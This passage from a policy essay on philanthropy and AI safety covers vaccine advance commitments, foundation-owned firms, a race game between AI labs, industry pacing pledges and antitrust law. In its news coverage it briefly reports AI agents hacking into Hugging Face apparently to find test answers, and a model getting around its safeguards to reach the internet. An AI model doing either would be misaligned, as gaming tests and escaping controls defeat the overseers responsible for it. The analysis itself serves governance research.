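where 200 million doses was the estimated yearly need. GSK and Pfizer each began with 30 million doses a year, so each could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. They received it as an extra $3.50 on each early dose, which doubled the price to $7 for about the first fifth of the contract. The link to quantity was important. With a simple bonus per dose, a company without competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

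By 2018 nearly half the children in the eligible countries were getting the vaccine. The programme reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Manufacturers had lowered the price to $2.90. In 2019 a third vaccine qualified, and the Indian company that made it reportedly planned to charge $2.

#### Did the promise cause this, and was it too generous?

The pneumococcal vaccine saved many lives at a low cost, but that doesn't show how much the advance commitment added. One vaccine for rich countries already existed, and versions suited to poor countries were in late trials. Kremer and colleagues compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international agency bought over roughly the same years without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine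 coverage did. At the rotavirus vaccine's rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

That is useful evidence, but a comparison of two vaccines cannot rule out other explanations. Kremer and colleagues helped design the programme, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside review of their paper, recommended further checks on its estimates.

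Activists complained that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues answer that donors should care about the lowest price at which companies would take part, which can be well above the cost of production. Donors don't know that price, and offering too little could lead to many deaths, while offering too much wastes some money. By one of their calculations, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price. But they concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90. The activists were probably right that donors overpaid, though offering $3.50 may still have been a sensible precaution.

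#### What an AI version would need

A commitment like this costs little if nobody succeeds, which should appeal to donors who can't tell good AI safety projects from bad ones. But the standard for success is hard to write. A trial can show whether a vaccine protects children, and the bacterium doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. If a fund promised $500 million for a tool that detects deceptive models, companies would build tools that did well on the fund's own examples, and a more capable model might behave differently from all of those examples.

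Donors could write a clearer standard for secure computer hardware or for inspections that several companies agree to accept. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize for starting inspections between AI labs is a small step in this direction. Software would also need a different payment formula from vaccines, because copying it costs almost nothing and factory capacity doesn't limit supply. The payment would have to depend on whether companies use the tool.

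### Open Philanthropy's investments outside AI

Open Philanthropy has also invested in food and medicine. Its investment in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat substitutes, shows that an investor may get little from an informal promise.

Impossible Foods already had venture capital and a popular burger when Open Philanthropy invested in 2016. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted plant-based chicken, eggs and fish, because farms keep far more chickens and fish than cattle. According to *Impossible Foods* (2017), Open Philanthropy "agreed informally" with the company's executives that its money would speed up work on several kinds of food. It hoped to bring important products forward by a few years. The financial terms are secret.

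Impossible Foods now sells "chicken" as well as "beef". But Open Philanthropy had asked specifically about whole-cut chicken, and the company didn't launch its first product with that texture until September 2026 (Impossible Foods, 2026). Open Philanthropy's investment may have sped up that product, or it may have changed nothing, since Bill Gates, Singapore's Temasek and two venture firms joined the same $75 million round, according to FoodBev.

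Customers have been a bigger problem for Impossible Foods than investors have. Its competitor Beyond Meat (2026) reported that sales fell 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, partly because of weak US demand for plant-based meat. A better product could help Impossible Foods, but investors can't make people buy it. AI safety companies that sell to ordinary businesses face the same risk, although demand for monitoring AI agents is growing much faster than demand for plant-based meat.

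#### Sherlock Biosciences

Open Philanthropy took more care with Sherlock Biosciences, a start-up using the gene-editing technology CRISPR to detect viruses. The aim was a cheap test that could identify any human virus within an hour and might catch a new pandemic early. Youngs and Somerville (2019), in *Explaining Our Bet on Sherlock Biosciences’ Innovations in Viral Diagnostics*, write that investors seemed more interested in other uses of the technology. Regulators approved 14 tests during one Ebola epidemic, but only two were available for the next.

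In January 2019 the funder therefore gave Sherlock a grant of up to $17.5 million over five years and bought shares in the company. The grant had a budget and milestones, and a joint committee met often to keep the virus test on track. The funder bought the shares to keep the whole company healthy, so that it could bring the test to market.

This arrangement had one early success in May 2020, when US regulators authorised Sherlock's laboratory test for COVID-19, the first CRISPR-based product they had allowed. But Sherlock later moved toward a home test for chlamydia and gonorrhoea, which has a much larger everyday market, and Open Philanthropy put in another $1.5 million, partly to expand a trial of such tests. OraSure, a maker of diagnostic tests, bought Sherlock in December 2024. Most of the price depended on approval of the home test, and the CRISPR technology was still in development,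 according to OraSure's *Form 8-K* (2024).

In July 2026, after comments from the regulator, OraSure withdrew its application for approval so it could revise it. It had already cut its estimate of what it would still owe for Sherlock by $22.6 million (OraSure, 2026). The universal virus test does not exist yet. The contract gave Open Philanthropy influence over how Sherlock used the grant, but after the grant ended, the company pursued what its customers wanted. Apollo Research warned about this drift in AI safety, and milestones delay it only while a donor keeps paying.

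Another of the funder's biotech investments, $6.5 million in Icosavax in 2020, did better financially. It was meant to support a new kind of vaccine, including one for COVID-19, and in late 2023 AstraZeneca agreed to buy the company for up to $1.1 billion. AstraZeneca was most interested in a vaccine against two other respiratory viruses. Youngs and Somerville argue that if none of the funder's companies fail, it is being too cautious. That is a good rule for a large portfolio, but a small donor who can afford only one such investment should expect to lose the money.

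### Foundations that own large companies

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. It owns about 28% of the company's capital but holds about 77% of the votes, because its shares carry extra voting rights. The profits pay for research and other grants. A foundation also controls the brewer Carlsberg, and such ownership is normal under Danish law.

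Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied foundation-owned companies for decades. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish companies owned by foundations survived longer than others, borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and had much more stable ownership. Earlier studies found them at least as profitable on average as companies with ordinary investors, although economists might expect them to do badly because nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if the business does well.

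The comparison probably overstates the benefits of foundation ownership, because founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already successful, and a business that can manage without outside capital is safer to begin with. Low debt and loyalty to managers can also make a company slow to react. There is therefore strong evidence that charitable ownership can work for a long time, but weaker evidence that it makes a company better.

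Henry Hansmann and Thomsen avoided part of this problem in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) by comparing 113 foundation-owned companies with one another. Companies performed better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that more distant directors behave more like owners and judge the business by its results. When OpenAI restructured, by contrast, nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

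Novo Nordisk has recently moved away from such separation. In 2025, after the company lost ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly, the foundation demanded a large change in the company's board. The chair and six other independent directors left, and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, took over as chair. The foundation could do this because it had enough votes. It also did not need to persuade outside investors to keep funding the company, which the OpenAI Foundation might have to do.

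#### When the mission and the company pull apart

The Hershey Trust, which controls the American chocolate company, exists to support a boarding school for poor children. In 2002 more than half its wealth was in Hershey shares, and its trustees decided to sell the company so the school would not depend on one business. Employees and residents of the company's home town feared for their jobs, and Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court and won a temporary block on the sale. The trustees then turned down an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing gum maker Wrigley.

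Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff studied Hershey's share price in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). After news of a possible sale came out, the price rose by over 25% more than market movements would explain. It fell by almost 12% when the trust cancelled the sale. They estimate that the cancellation cost the school's trust about $850 million. The town kept its main employer, but the trust's purpose was to help the school's children.

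Of these conditions, stable ownership is the one AI companies come closest to meeting, at least on paper, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have bodies with lasting power to choose directors. But Hershey's trustees only needed money from their company, so selling it would have served their mission. A foundation that owns an AI company to keep it safe cannot spread its risks in the same way, because each voting share it sells to pay for grants reduces its control.

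## Can rival AI companies agree to be careful, and can charities help them?

A charity that controlled one AI company would still have to worry about the others. If its company spent six months testing a model, a rival could release a similar one in the meantime. Every company might prefer that they all test for six months, yet none would want to do it alone.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies are each about to build a more capable model. Each can be careful, which takes longer, or fast. The table shows what a company earns after subtracting its own losses from accidents.

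| | If the rival is careful | If the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful company gets | 4 | 0 |
| A fast company gets | 5 | 1 |

If the rival is careful, a company earns 5 by going fast and 4 by being careful. If the rival is fast, it earns 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. So each company goes fast whatever it expects the other to do, and each ends up with 1 when they could have had 4 each by both being careful.

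If the companies agree to be careful, and inspectors or penalties cut the reward for cheating on a careful rival from 5 to 3, mutual care becomes stable, because a company that breaks the agreement drops from 4 to 3. But mutual haste is also stable, because a company that turns careful while its rival is still fast drops from 1 to 0.

Which of the two happens depends on trust. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is careful. A careful company can expect 4*p*, and a fast one 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Being careful is better if

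4p > 1 + 2p, or p > 1/2

Without the inspections, a fast company can expect 1 + 4*p* and a careful one only 4*p*, so going fast is better however much the companies trust each other. Bringing rivals together to build trust therefore has no effect in this game until somebody can catch or punish cheating.

A law can do more than an agreement. If the government fined every fast company 2 units, two fast companies would get −1 each. Each company would then do better by being careful, whatever its rival did.

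Real companies face this choice repeatedly, which makes it easier for them to stay careful. Suppose each company stays careful until the other cheats, then goes fast permanently. Neither gains by cheating if, after each round, there is at least a 25% chance that the race will continue for another. If a company can cheat for two rounds before anyone notices, the chance has to be at least 50%. Inspections help even without fines, because they reveal cheating sooner.

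### The conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out five conditions that make rivals more likely to cooperate. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. Each condition matches a number in the game.

| Condition | Number in the game | What might improve it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p*, the chance that the rival is careful | Evidence that rivals keep their promises |
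| Shared upside | The 4 for both being careful | Customers who pay more for AI they can trust |
| Low exposure | The 0 for being careful alone | Customers or recruits who prefer a careful company |
| Low advantage | The 5 for cheating | Inspections, fines and lawsuits |
| Shared downside | The 1 for both being fast | Companies seeing how much an accident would cost them all |

Small improvements can add up. If a careful company with a fast rival got 0.5 instead of 0, and cheating still yielded 3, each company would need only a one-in-three chance that the other was careful.

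Drug companies also race one another, but they don't usually skip safety tests to get ahead. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, lawsuits and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. These pressures are weaker in AI, for much the same reasons that the market underpays for safety work.

They also admit that the game is too simple. A company can be more or less careful, it can neglect safety without meaning to, and rivals may disagree about whether anyone has broken a promise. Their analysis assumes that being first brings a large advantage, which is not true in every market. Very rapid progress would make cooperation harder than it is in the repeated game, because a company that expects one decisive lead has little reason to care about later rounds.

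### The Partnership on AI

Technology companies set up the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a nonprofit where they could work out good practice with academics and campaign groups. Its first money came from multi-year grants by Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. It now also raises money from foundations, and it takes its main corporate gifts without conditions so that companies can't steer its agenda. Its foundation funding includes a $500,000 grant in May 2026 from a pooled fund called Humanity AI (Partnership on AI, 2026).

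The partnership has produced useful public resources, including a database of harm caused by AI systems, which later became a separate nonprofit, and guidance on releasing models safely. Its effect on its members is harder to find. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 after about a year, saying that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Access Now wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, which a body that works by agreement with companies was never likely to deliver. But its complaint that companies did not regularly consult campaign groups is more serious, because such consultation was much of the reason to have a partnership.

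Baidu, the first Chinese company to join, also left. *Baidu leaves Partnership on AI* attributes this mainly to tension between the United States and China, although membership also cost companies an estimated few hundred thousand dollars. The partnership lost one of its few links to the Chinese companies that American developers cite as a reason to hurry.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

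Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a narrower body, to work on the risks of the most capable models. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists its aims as safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with outsiders, and supporting the use of AI to address social problems.

Much of the Frontier Model Forum's work is technical. Members agreed on a definition of "red teaming", deliberately probing an AI system for harmful behaviour. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how a developer can find out whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Novices act out the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and the developer compares how often each group succeeds. If every company tests in roughly the same way, outsiders can compare the results,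 and any common limit would depend on such comparisons.

The Forum also began developing a process in 2023 for members to share the weaknesses and dangerous abilities they find in their models, and ways to deal with them. If one company discovers a trick that gets past its safeguards, the others can check their own models before criminals do. Companies have a good reason to share this information because an accident at one damages trust in all of them, but they have much less reason to tell a rival that they cut a safety test short.

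The Forum's stated aims do not include inspecting or punishing its members. It can advise them on good practice, but it lacks the power of the US nuclear industry's own inspection body, which is backed by a government regulator.

Charities have helped fund the Forum's work through the AI Safety Fund, which the four companies and several donors launched in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The donors included the McGovern and Packard foundations, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, who also owned Anthropic shares. The fund was meant to pay independent researchers, mainly to develop new ways to test models for dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* reports two rounds of grants, the first beginning in April 2024. The fund added new grantees in December 2025 and will spend its remaining money on narrowly defined research projects.

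A nonprofit called the Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, with advice from a committee that included company experts. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The companies' own industry body now manages money intended for independent research on their models. It may still choose projects well, but researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to soften their criticism of the companies.

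The fund added some independent research that the companies might not have paid for separately. But it was small, and Coefficient Giving gave about 35 times as much to AI safety in 2025 alone. No company had to change how it built or released models in return for the donors' money. A donor who wanted such a change would have had to ask for it, for example by giving only if researchers got access to models before release.

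### "Pacing the Frontier"

A cheaper effort may have had more effect. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI would soon do most AI research and that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to control it. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

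The signatories wanted the option to slow down, but were not yet asking anyone to use it. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist and Google's head of AI safety. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on the day the statement came out that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed it.

Many of them disagreed about what should come next. A Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement mostly because it let everyone see that others also thought coordination might be necessary. He wanted companies to start designing the methods before the government got involved.

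Schulman's reason fits the game well. A researcher at OpenAI who privately wants to slow down learns little from her own opinion, but more from seeing the leaders of Anthropic and Meta's research on the same list. A company would have had trouble organising such a list, because its rivals would have suspected a trick. The statement raised trust but did not change the reward for cheating, and it acknowledged this by asking for tools that did not exist.

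### Amodei's three steps

About six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI development, and a group of OpenAI agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to. The agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

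He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents. Banks already have government supervisors working inside them in this way.
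2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. Some of this would need government help, partly because of antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic promised to take the first step whether or not anyone else did. This step matters most for the game because the other two depend on companies being able to see what their rivals are doing.

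Sam Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. He also saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk agreed with the call to slow down, but expected research to continue and thought companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. That is a much weaker promise, because a model used only internally can still speed up the company's research and escape the company's control.

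The US and Chinese governments were less keen. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China said the plan came from a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two countries have since taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful but would not limit AI development.

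Other critics objected to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a race for profit makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and about to sell shares. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said a few powerful companies in one country should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

Even if Amodei is sincere, these critics can be right that a slowdown suits whoever is ahead. That unequal benefit also makes an agreement harder to keep. Suppose mutual care is worth 4 to the leader but only 2 to a company in third place, because it would stay there. If a penalty cuts the reward for cheating to 3, the leader does better by keeping the agreement, but the third-place company still gains by going fast.

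### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models are to have:

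1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and keep it from getting into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

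The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The agreement was a real change because Meta, Nvidia and xAI had now endorsed outside audits too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) confirms that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

But the accord doesn't limit how fast companies build more capable models, and setting such a limit was the point of Amodei's proposal. It also creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or agreed way to test. Each company can therefore pick an auditor and a method that suit it. The auditors report to the company's own board, so rivals may never find out if it fails, and in that case the audit does little to build trust between them.

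Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might make sense one day. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" and he treated the job as done.

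### What companies did alone

Two companies have slowed down by themselves, though not by much, even though no company does so in the simple game. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, after a model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

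Caution evidently has some private benefits that the game leaves out. A break-in by a company's own agents is embarrassing and expensive. Amodei adds that recruits often choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It raises a careful company's payoff when its rivals are fast, though Amodei is not a neutral judge of how well it works. He also concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, which also speeds up the field.

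In the same announcement, Amodei calls for a law that would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block a dangerous model and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but thinks every company should have to wait at least four times as long. The game predicts that a company will do less alone than it would accept for all, so this difference isn't hypocrisy.

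Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published their own proposal. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to raise those limits as safeguards and human abilities improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, starting with whether people can still monitor what the model does. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and they asked other leading developers to promise the same (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

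They also said that OpenAI itself makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). But their essay does not give the level of the first limit, name anyone to check it or set a penalty for crossing it. With no one checking and no penalty, the reward for cheating is still 5.

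### What exactly would they limit?

Companies can only agree on a limit if they can measure it. Pachocki had suggested a measure on 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Perplexity* is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Pachocki argues that ordinary tests go out of date once models can pass them, while perplexity has stayed informative for years. OpenAI published its figures even though they help competitors.

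Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures. He welcomed the openness but thought perplexity was a poor limit by itself. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers later use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and can make it far more capable without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models on an index that combines many tests of ability.

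| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement not to go below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. Kaplan also expects companies to find ways to game the number. Worse, a limit on the first stage could push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

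A limit on computing power would also have gaps. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. A METR employee quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers perplexity to computing power as a measure because much of the recent progress comes from using the same computers more efficiently.

Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors working inside the company, and a delay before a new model helps build the next one. This seems right, but a combination is harder to negotiate than a single number because each company will want the tests on which its own models look least alarming.

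### What charities can add

Bringing rival companies together costs little, and charities have shown that they can do it. But it is the help companies need least now, because the White House accord already commits six of them to regular meetings. A charity could still help by including people the companies would not invite, or by keeping talks with Chinese researchers going when governments are in dispute.

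Setting standards needs a neutral party more. OpenAI calculates its perplexity figures with its own software, which outsiders can't check, and companies split text into pieces differently, so their figures are hard to compare. A charity could keep a secret collection of text and score every company's model on it, character by character. It would need access to models that companies guard closely, and the result would not answer Kaplan's main objection, but no company could choose the text used to test its model. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution argues that rules will have less force without scientifically valid tests. Companies have little reason to pay for tests that might hold them back, so a grant would probably fund work that would not otherwise happen.

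Verification is worth the most because it cuts the 5 to 3. It is also the work for which a charity depends most on the company's permission. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. No outsider could have learned this from public models. But Anthropic redacted some of the most important findings, including the analysis of what might slow progress down.

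An agreement between rival companies needs a trusted outsider who can tell the others whether each company kept its promise, and whom no company can dismiss for reporting that it didn't. The outsider only has to give a yes or no, so companies can keep their legitimate secrets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize for starting inspections between labs is meant to help meet this need, and it could be larger than the whole AI Safety Fund.

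The case against all this is that a respected charity can make a weak promise look strong. Tabassi warned in September that until companies make their commitments firm and public, independent audits would be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" measure. If politicians believe that outside experts are handling the problem, they may not pass a law, and in the game the law is what removes the bad outcome altogether. Sacks's reaction to the accord shows that this worry is plausible.

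So far there is little sign that charities have displaced a law. The Trump administration opposed strict rules long before the accord, and the statement that Guidelight and Encode helped to organise asked for government action rather than trust in companies. Within three months, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to calling for legislation. The risk is greater for a charity that takes part in a company scheme year after year, as members of the Partnership on AI do, because staying looks like approval but it becomes awkward to leave.

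A charity can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what would make it leave and saying so publicly. An evaluator's obvious conditions are that the company gives it the access it promised and lets it report a breach. But the threat only works if the company would lose something when the charity left. Access Now's resignation from the Partnership on AI was public and well argued, yet the Partnership still had 126 member organisations in 2024. An evaluator's departure is much more likely to matter if the company needs its approval to win the trust of rivals, insurers or customers.

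## Does competition law allow AI companies to slow down together?

AI companies can probably share warnings, study safety together and agree on how to test models without breaking US law. An agreement to train or release models more slowly is much riskier, even if safety is the only motive. Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, restricts deals between rivals but mostly doesn't restrict what a company decides by itself. So OpenAI and Anthropic took little legal risk when each slowed down on its own, but agreeing to slow down together would have carried a large legal risk.

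### Why a safety motive is a weak defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that companies cannot defend them by showing that they did some good. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

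The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court might treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output. If the court decided that the agreement's sole purpose was to restrict production, a safety argument would be unlikely to make it lawful.

The rule of reason leaves little room for safety arguments either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that courts may consider only how an agreement affects competition. Anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in some industry has to ask Congress for an exception.

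Suppose three AI companies agree to test their next models for an extra six months, and this halves the chance of a disaster. Under the Court's reasoning, the lower risk would not count in their favour. They would have to show that the agreement helped competition, perhaps because customers buy more from an industry they trust. They would have a better case if they agreed to hold back only models with a specific, measurable danger, since courts usually apply the rule of reason to product safety standards.

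### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose a company discovers that its new model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. It could work with its rivals in four ways, listed from safest to riskiest under competition law.

| Agreement | What the companies do | How a US court would probably judge it | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on hazards | The company tells rivals how to check their own models | Rule of reason, and usually lawful | Sharing technical details but not prices, costs or release dates |
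| Joint safety research | They pay for work on better safeguards | Rule of reason | A written agreement that leaves each free to do its own research |
| Common testing standards | They agree how to measure the danger | Rule of reason, unless the standard is a cover for excluding a rival | An open process, with each company deciding how to act on its score |
| Limits on training or release | They agree not to release any model above a certain score | Possibly illegal in itself | A government order or a new law |

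The best precedent for sharing information about hazards is a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law. The agencies advised that well-designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement may not settle questions about release dates or the pace of development.

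Companies are cautious even about the safest kind of cooperation. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust worries had made members careful about discussing how to detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. He said they had not discussed how to stop it. Industry bodies that want legal protection have a reason to emphasise such worries, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that even an unfounded fear of a lawsuit can deter useful work.

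Joint research can include pooling computing power or building models specifically for safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Joint research becomes legally riskier if the partners also reveal when their next models are due.

Testing standards can hurt competitors more directly. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a testing threshold can influence whether a rival's model reaches the market. Companies in other industries have used standards to keep rivals out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its code. A plastic pipe maker sued and won damages.

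When companies promise each other how they will respond to a bad result on a shared test, the test becomes a limit. One such promise, listed by Felstead, is to pause development whenever a model crosses a safety threshold. Existing law protects this promise the least, though it may be the most useful one rivals could make.

### Existing protections and their gaps

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason. Antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim three times their losses, but research partners can limit this to actual losses by notifying the government within 90 days of signing an agreement. The Act does not cover companies' promises to delay their own products. Just Security adds that notification is rarely practical because safety researchers often need to act too quickly for a formal contract.

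Since 2004, standards bodies have been able to get similar protection if they have open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. The protection does not cover the companies that take part.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, and neither prevents customers or state governments from suing. The department can later change its position.

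General guidance would be quicker to use, but the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should contain, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). They had not issued a replacement by July.

Government involvement gives companies immunity from competition law only if it has legal force. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave the companies no immunity. The White House accord creates no legal duty, so it would offer little protection for a joint slowdown, though it makes a federal lawsuit over the agreed safety checks less likely.

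The Defense Production Act offers a more formal route. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participating companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Using it to hold back a product would be much more unusual.

A law requiring every company to wait would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with one another. Rivals may campaign together for such a law, since the Supreme Court has held that joint petitioning of the government does not violate the Sherman Act. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement asking for government action, therefore carried little antitrust risk.

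### The bill in Congress

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would permit some joint slowdowns. It is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It covers serious risks such as weapons development, theft by hostile countries, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. Companies could share information about these risks and could also agree to delay training or release, as long as they:

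- send the Justice Department written notice beforehand, describing the specific risk and the scope of the delay
- act in good faith and only to reduce the risk, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving another purpose
- prove both points themselves if somebody sues them.

The companies would not need the department's approval before starting. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose, or if he could show that the delay was likely to make the risks worse overall, for example by letting a hostile country take the lead.

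The bill has two weaknesses. Its express ban on price-fixing and dividing markets applies only to the part about sharing information, so the main safeguard for delays is the test of purpose. The notices would also be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not know why a better model was late or who had agreed to delay it. A short public summary would help fix this.

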